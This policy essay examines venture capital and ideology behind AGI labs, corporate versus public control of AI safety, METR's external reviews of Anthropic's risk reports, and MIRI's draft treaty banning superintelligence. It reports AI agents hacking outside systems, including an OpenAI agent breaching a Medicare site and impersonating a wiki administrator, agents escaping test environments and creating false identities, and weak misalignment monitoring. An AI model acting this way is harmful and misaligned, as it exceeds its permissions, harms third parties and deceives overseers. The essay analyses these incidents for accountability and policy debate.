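Venture capital may also have shaped the labs. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that investors are drawn to promises too vast and distant for anyone to check. People can test whether a narrow product such as insulin works, but a company that promises to transform civilisation can keep changing its story. The paper treats venture capital more as a complement to libertarian and longtermist ideas than as an alternative explanation, because those ideas let investors present a gamble as a duty to humanity.

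The theory fits investors' enthusiasm in the 2020s better than it fits the beginning. Few investors were interested in DeepMind in 2010, when its promise was vaguest. Investors did pay for a story, but the systems they funded also kept improving, which has made the paper's assumption that AGI was not technically feasible much harder to maintain.

For Anthropic, however, the availability of venture capital weakens the case for the circle's influence. If Jaan Tallinn is right that ordinary investors would have funded the first round, Anthropic did not need the money it took from the circle.

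Finally, governments spent very little on AI. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that American government agencies outside defence had allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. If a lack of public money was the problem, public projects should have done well where they had it, and there is a little evidence that they did. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open language model about the size of GPT-3. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, and no public project has caught up with the leading labs since. Weak public funding helps explain, without any appeal to ideology, why those labs are private, although distrust of government may be one reason the funding was weak.

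### Labs with other ancestors

Labs that did not grow out of the circle are the best test of how much its ideas mattered. Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence, and in 2025 he set up a division for superintelligence. DeepSeek has even less connection with California. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023 with the fund's money and declared AGI its goal.

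These companies are counterexamples to the strongest reading of the TESCREAL thesis, that nobody would pursue AGI without the ideology. They also show that private labs do not need libertarian founders. China's government is quite willing to run enterprises itself, and in 2021 a state-backed institute in Beijing announced a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Yet private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since built the best-known Chinese models. Cost and competition seem to favour private labs under very different governments.

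Thiel sat on Meta's board until 2022, and Zuckerberg once chose a Culture novel for his public reading list. A defender of the thesis could argue from these ties that Meta isn't really outside the circle. But if such ties are enough to put a company inside it, hardly any large American technology company would be left to test the theory on.

A better reply is that Meta and DeepSeek announced their goal only after ChatGPT had shown that it might be profitable, and described it in words that Legg and Ben Goertzel had helped popularize. Their entry is evidence that the race can now continue without believers, but not that it could have started without them.

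The transhumanist and libertarian circle probably mattered most in 2010, when DeepMind was seeking money to build AGI. Deep learning would not become fashionable for another two years, so DeepMind had few possible investors, whereas OpenAI later had Musk's money and Anthropic had many possible investors. If Thiel's fund had refused, DeepMind's founders might have given up or waited. After 2012 they would have found it much easier to raise money, and Google and its competitors were about to spend heavily on neural networks in any case. The circle may therefore have brought the open pursuit of AGI forward by a few years, but this is a guess that cannot be tested.

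## Should AI safety be left to private firms?

The frontier AI labs now make most of the important decisions about AI safety themselves. In the United States, each developer decides whether a new model is safe enough to train, to use in its own research and to sell. State laws such as California's require developers to publish their safety plans and report some accidents, but no general law requires a government official to approve a model first.

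### Who agreed to the risk?

Max More wanted people to judge for themselves the risks of self-experimentation and take responsibility for the results. But a company that builds something its own leaders think might kill everyone is experimenting on eight billion other people without their consent. Libertarians have reason to take this objection more seriously than most. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people may forbid an action that puts others at serious risk, as long as they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

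On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits took a similar complaint to court in San Francisco, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

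Those warnings help the plaintiffs, because the companies can hardly dismiss a danger that their own leaders have described. But California's unfair competition law may be a poor fit. Since 2004 private parties have been able to sue under it only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverted to fighting the disputed practice can count as such a loss, which should help the nonprofits. Even so, a judge may well think that the legislature should settle a question this large.

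Defenders of the companies can answer that societies constantly impose risks on people without asking each of them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a power station can poison people who never use its electricity. Delaying AI would also harm people without their consent if AI would have led to a cure for their illness. So consent can't mean that every person on Earth has a veto. But public bodies, rather than the companies that make cars or run power stations, decide how much risk from them is acceptable.

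Putting a government in charge does not guarantee consent either. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded that it would not, but the public had no say in whether to rely on their calculations. An elected government also answers only to its own citizens, while a dangerous AI could easily harm people in other countries.

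### Can a company keep its promises?

A developer that finds a danger in its own model may have to choose between delaying the model and earning money from it, while its rivals carry on. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, began a public campaign about this conflict of interest on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). By then, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

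According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the signatories had few views in common but were all alarmed by a firm that had come to see its own dominance as good for everyone. Nate Soares, who announced MIRI's policy of keeping research private, signed alongside Émile Torres, who helped coin the word TESCREAL to attack people like Soares. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and runs a company called Extropic, also signed.

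Constantin lists three charges from the centre's announcement: that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Good evidence supports the first two charges, but the centre's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, since the company published the new policy and a co-founder discussed it with *Time*. The word better describes how Anthropic handled the draft bill, which it circulated in confidence.

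The campaign's choice of target is harder to defend. The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but criticised Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair complaint about advertising, but if critics attack only companies that make safety promises, other companies may learn not to make any. Some signatories also run AI companies.

Dario Amodei had answered many of the same complaints a few weeks earlier, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine recent actions that worried him. One was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained several cases in which its models broke into strangers' computers. Anthropic later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,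 2026) reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled some of these matters better, but said its sacrifices for safety far outweighed them. His examples included supporting California's law when regulation was unpopular, using strict filters against biological weapons, quarrelling with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

These sacrifices are better evidence than any pledge, because they cost money. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei's strategy also gives the company little reason to sacrifice its place at the frontier. He believes Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from there, so he would see falling behind as a loss for safety as well as for shareholders. Calvin quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".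 A firm that believes this may give up a great deal of revenue without ever slowing down.

Companies have selfish reasons to be careful. If a firm's model hacks its customers, those customers will leave and sue. This deterrent works reasonably well when people can trace the harm to one company and somebody is still able to collect damages, but not for a catastrophe that destroys society, including the courts.

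### What can outsiders check?

Companies' mixed motives would matter less if outsiders could see what the companies were doing. Anthropic has gone further than most to allow this, so its dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are a good test of how much a voluntary arrangement can achieve.

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that claim in May and agreed with it, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was too small to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including METR's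 own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could automate a whole field of research.

Anthropic's second report, in August, was 186 pages long. It raised the company's own rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, including that it had let unrestricted agents use sensitive resources without monitoring.

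On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

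Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models could not do serious damage without people noticing, that they would not try to, and that somebody would stop them if they did. But it considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe misalignment that nobody knew about.

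Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so they could not rely much on the claim that the models had good goals. They could not rely much on monitoring either, because the internal version of the report contained examples, left out of the public one, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their main reason for comfort was that the models had limited abilities. This reason will disappear as models improve, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk when it came.

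In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company admitted privately that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to two.

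By November METR had much better access. Amodei had promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and called on other labs to do the same. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that from October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators were free to give their overall conclusions about risk, but the public did not see most of the reasons for them.

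In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. The embedded evaluators also differ from the supervisors who work inside some banks, to whom Amodei had compared them, because those supervisors represent the state and the bank cannot remove them.

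Gyges is right about METR's authority but underrates what even weak outside scrutiny can do. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models got into other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might not have discovered the missed records if it had not been preparing to share records with METR.

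### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents caused a more public failure of disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team recorded it.

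Even then, OpenAI sent an email to a mailbox for the public to report security problems. Staff noticed it a day and a half later in a routine check. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agents might have compromised three other government systems.

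OpenAI had some excuses for the delay. It found the breach only because it searched old records for problems, it saw no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and it told Australia without a court order. But researchers who find a flaw in someone's software normally tell the owner straight away. Here the company responsible for the intrusion also decided when its victim would learn of it. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI also seems to have known for months, without saying so, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator.

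A legal duty to report would help, but only if it covered cases like this. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines these incidents largely by death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so the rule probably would not have applied. The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

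### Who ends up with the power?

If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, the companies that own it could gain more influence than any company has ever had. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

The usual answer is that competition keeps any one company in check. Several firms now have comparable models, and customers can move between them. Peterson and colleagues also hoped that many AGIs would restrain one another. But this depends on the leading firms staying close in capability, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap. Calvin's list included Anthropic's own figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If such help makes the leader even faster, competition could end when the public needs it most. Competition also does nothing to prevent accidents,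 and may cause more by giving every firm a reason to hurry.

People who want to make AI safe can look just as worrying to outsiders. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to take actions that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. For example, Holden Karnofsky's foundation gave OpenAI a large grant partly to be close to the people building AI, and Anthropic's founders decided that a careful company had to be at the frontier.

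Ngo thought society defends itself against groups that behave like this. He acknowledged that people easily exaggerate the effect of bad publicity and that trying to avoid it can do more harm than the publicity itself. But he argued that damage to a group's reputation builds up and encourages a feeling of "us vs them" that makes it harder to find out what is true. He gave the dispute over open-source AI as the clearest example. The coalition that formed against Anthropic two years later fits his argument well, since it included advocates of open-source AI who thought a safety company was trying to amass power.

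Some readers objected that this was an odd complaint from an employee of OpenAI, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and might benefit if safety advocates had less influence. Ngo did write in his essay that AGI companies are also strongly power-seeking, but he focused on safety groups because he thought the public already took this into account when judging companies.

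His critics had a better objection, that cooperating with others is hard to distinguish from keeping quiet about policies one believes are necessary. Any group that wants a law needs influence. Ngo's term covers both a campaigner who asks parliament to regulate AI and a founder who raises billions to build it. His warning seems to apply more strongly to the founder, because the campaigner is asking for power to go to officials whom voters can eventually remove.

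### What speaks for the firms

The companies employ most of the people who know how to train the largest models, and they control the computers needed to study them. A regulator without such experts may have to rely on staff from the firms it regulates. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators' lack of expertise is as much an argument for paying them better as for leaving the firms alone. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute can already test frontier models for dangerous behaviour. But Moody describes one such test in which AI agents created false identities to deceive people outside it, so public evaluators can have containment problems too.

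States are also slow to regulate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. In between, ChatGPT appeared and the industry changed almost completely. A company can change its safety rules in a week, whether to strengthen or weaken them.

The most serious argument for private control is that a government might use the technology for war or repression. A company can sell people an unpleasant product, but it has no army or prisons. When Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon, it could refuse the Pentagon's demands and then defend itself in court, which a government laboratory could not have done. This protection is fairly weak, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead, but having several private firms at least gives people inside and outside government more chances to object.

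This is a good argument against giving the state a monopoly, but a much weaker one against safety rules, because a government can require tests of AI models without owning them, as it does with medicines.

### What could take its place?

The main alternatives differ in how much work they would take away from the companies. The table compares how well each would address the four objections.

| Arrangement | Consent | Conflict of interest | Verification | Concentration of power |
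|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with public audits | Elected governments set the acceptable risk | Smaller, since developers no longer judge themselves | Good, if auditors can see everything | Firms keep the technology |
| The EU's present powers | For Europeans only | Smaller for models on sale in Europe | Good for models on sale, doubtful for internal ones | Little change |
| International public laboratory | Broad, if many countries join | No shareholders, but national rivalries remain | Depends on its rules | Very high, if it replaces the firms |
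| National security project | One country's citizens at most | Military rivalry replaces profit | Poor, because the work is secret | Very high |

Licensing would require a developer to get permission before it trained or released a model above some level of computing power or ability. Auditors would report to the regulator, and the developer could not fire them or veto their findings. This would remove the main weaknesses of METR's position. The regulator could also act on trade secrets while keeping them confidential, so it would not have to choose between publishing dangerous details and taking the company's word.

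Regulators with good access may still fail to act, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved complaints about how it was run. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. An AI regulator would also have to decide what counts as safe enough when, as METR found, even the developer cannot confidently rule out misalignment. A licence in one country also does not bind developers in another.

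The European Union already has part of such a system. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with $50 billion in annual sales would pay at most $1.5 billion, less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The power to keep a model off the European market is probably a greater threat.

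The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law does not cover such cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the companies and the Commission may dispute whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as such testing. If the companies win, the law will not apply to the internal models that now cause some of the worst incidents.

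A public laboratory would go further by moving the work itself out of private firms. Demis Hassabis has suggested an international centre modelled on CERN. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. Because it would have no competitors, it could stop whenever its researchers found a danger, and no company could justify haste by pointing to a less careful rival. Its member countries would share the benefits.

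An international laboratory that joined the existing firms would be one more competitor, and probably a weak one. CERN's annual budget is well under two billion Swiss francs, while Anthropic alone has made computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A laboratory that replaced the firms would need every major power to close its own projects and trust the inspectors. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have given an international authority similar control over all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused to submit to inspections and penalties that it could not veto, and the plan failed. An international AI monopoly would also leave a few people inside it in a position to seize power, a point Steven Byrnes makes about any such project.

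A national security project would be easier to start, since it needs only one government. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Such a project could protect a model from foreign spies better than a company can, and it would not have to please investors. But the race would continue, with governments competing instead of companies. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that China would see such a project as an attempt to dominate the world and might sabotage it.

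Military secrecy could also be much worse than commercial secrecy. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the truth did not become official until 1992. By comparison, OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and the Australian parliament had the correspondence within six months.

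## Why did the first planners turn to asking governments for a ban?

In 2000 Yudkowsky advised Singularitarians to evade any law against AI, and for most of the next two decades his institute, MIRI, tried to solve the problem privately. It now asks governments to ban the kind of AI it was founded to build. MIRI's statements show the change took about three years, starting at the end of 2020.

### From research to politics

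The change began with a failed research programme. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the confidential work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He had hoped to make AI possible to align by building it on new foundations instead of the automated training behind today's models. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the theory was wrong, or the problem was very hard. He also thought slow progress was little use if AGI might arrive first.

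Before turning to governments, MIRI spent the next two years looking for another technical plan. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim". OpenAI then released ChatGPT and, in March 2023, GPT-4. That month an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and he explained what he wanted instead in an article for TIME.

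He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

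He explained two days later that he meant conventional strikes, not nuclear ones as some readers had thought. He said the allies should be ready to carry them out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. The proposal is still alarming, since he accepted some risk of nuclear war. He did not expect governments to adopt it, and said he had spent 20 years trying to find other options.

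In a strategy update that January, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably matter more than research from then on. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and people had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Yudkowsky's article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan even less likely to succeed. If governments would not stop AI yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later.

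Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed. She argued in a footnote that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and did not count on much regulatory success within three years. But in May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as "Shut it Down". By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

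### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and that the goals behind that behaviour may make the AI act quite differently once it is more powerful. Natural selection, for example, favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants enjoy artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy. A superintelligence with strange goals might destroy people without hating them, simply by using up what they need to live.

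This is a good argument that an AI's goals could go badly wrong, but a weaker one that they must. The case for a ban does not depend on the stronger claim. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented MIRI's draft treaty and argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

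The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits are on the number of operations used in training and the number of chips in one place. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
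| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The draft's upper limit on computing is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times the limit. Companies could keep running existing models, but inspectors would have access to their data centres. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

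Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The chips would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a large secret run impractical. But they could reach 10²² in about a week, so a small group could evade the lower limit fairly easily.

The limits would also become outdated unless research stopped. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years. The draft therefore forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Officials could interview these researchers,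 track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations.

Among their precedents, they mention the American export rules on cryptography that the cypherpunks had opposed.

Enforcement would begin with export controls and economic sanctions. If those failed, members of the alliance could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. Yudkowsky admitted in 2023 that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to attack a country that had not joined. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Without it, he thought, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, however, has argued that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb and led Iraq to start a larger, secret programme.

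The draft may also have come late. In August 2025, existing models did not seem obviously capable of contributing much to building a superintelligence, so the draft treated them as safe to leave running. It warned that monitoring would become much harder if that changed. Claude now does a good deal of Anthropic's AI development, so inspectors might have to check what models are working on as well as how companies train them.

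### Which premises changed?

The biggest change was that Yudkowsky came to think alignment would be harder. In 2001 he expected the leading projects to have the researchers most likely to make an AI safe. By 2023 he thought that the work could easily take 30 years and that no laboratory had a credible plan. A race to build the first superintelligence only makes sense if somebody can build a safe one, because otherwise it does not matter who wins.

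He also came to think better of the public. His early writing assumed that voters and officials would not understand the problem. In 2023 friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause extinction, they tended to suggest not building it. He found this response saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years.

The third change is that large-scale computing has become easy to see. MIRI's 2024 update did not mention this, but the draft treaty would be unenforceable without it. Some people who share MIRI's fears doubt that this visibility will help for long. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Steven Byrnes said that superintelligence needs ideas much more than computing power. If he is right, limits on chips would only delay superintelligence.

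Yudkowsky still believed that one dangerous AI anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. In 2001 he had used this to argue that a ban was pointless, because some countries would refuse to join. By 2023 he had concluded that the countries that joined would have to impose the ban on the rest. Under his 2008 classification, this changed the ban from a strategy that needed everyone's consent to one that needed only a powerful majority willing to use force.

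MIRI's hopes for the distant future have not changed much either. MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would first like to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Oliver Habryka calls the ban a "pivotal act", MIRI's old term for a decisive task, such as melting every GPU, that it had wanted an AI to carry out. MIRI now wants inspectors to control the GPUs instead.

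### A libertarian's exception

Yudkowsky did not come to support regulation in general. One example of a broken system in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* was that some sick American babies were not given a safer liquid food, which regulators had not approved. In a note he added to the TIME article, he said the laws that let residents block new housing were wrong.

The note was mainly a reply to libertarians who accused him of calling for violence. He answered that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape, and that he had only been frank about this. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and said he would not endorse shooting a city councillor for enforcing a bad housing law.

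This will not persuade an anarcho-capitalist, who objects to the state's use of force even when it is lawful. A libertarian who accepts a minimal state can agree more easily, because the main job of such a state is to stop people from killing one another. If building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, forbidding it is closer to self-defence than to telling people how to live. The usual case for markets also assumes that people survive their mistakes. Competitors can learn from a company's failure, but Yudkowsky wrote that with superintelligence "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."

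His principles of 2000 already allowed people to suppress a project that attacked others. He now thinks simply building a superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the same response.

Hayek's objection to planners applies only partly to a ban, because officials can count chips without knowing how to run an economy. But under MIRI's draft they would also have to decide which ideas in computer science are dangerous, and they might easily forbid useful research or miss a breakthrough.

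### Two conditions and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

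The second condition departs further from the plans of 2000, when Yudkowsky thought a vote on how to build a superintelligence would only make an engineering question political. Under the Statement, a team that had proved its AI safe would still need the public's agreement. But the Statement did not explain who would decide whether the conditions had been met, or whether a majority in one country could speak for people elsewhere.

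Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law banning artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office complained that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, but had done little to honour those promises.

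The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. It would pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing such AI and get approval before releasing it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals who broke the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

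The definition in the summary is a problem because it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition, but reported that the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people. Some existing models have deceived their users, so whether the ban covered them would depend on how officials applied the term.

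Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It also gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Even if passed, the bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

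A ban in only one country would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Thiel and the fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, who helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, now regards its proposal as a greater danger than AI. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour who rules the world in Christian prophecy. According to recordings obtained by *The Guardian*, he said that in this century "the Antichrist is a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

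Thiel's argument does not depend on the theology. He accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a catastrophe, but he thinks the usual political answer is a world government, which people would accept only if they were frightened enough. If that government became a tyranny, it might never end, because nobody could escape it and no rival state could defeat it. He also fears that without technological progress, politics will become a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

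Some proposals for global control do come from fear of technology. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by Bostrom, considers what it might take to survive if a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. It describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Bostrom did not recommend building it, but he argued that stronger global governance and preventive policing might be the only protection in such a world.

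Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. They want to keep the coalition's powers narrow and subject to safeguards. They could add that a treaty in which the United States and China can each block the other is very different from a world state.

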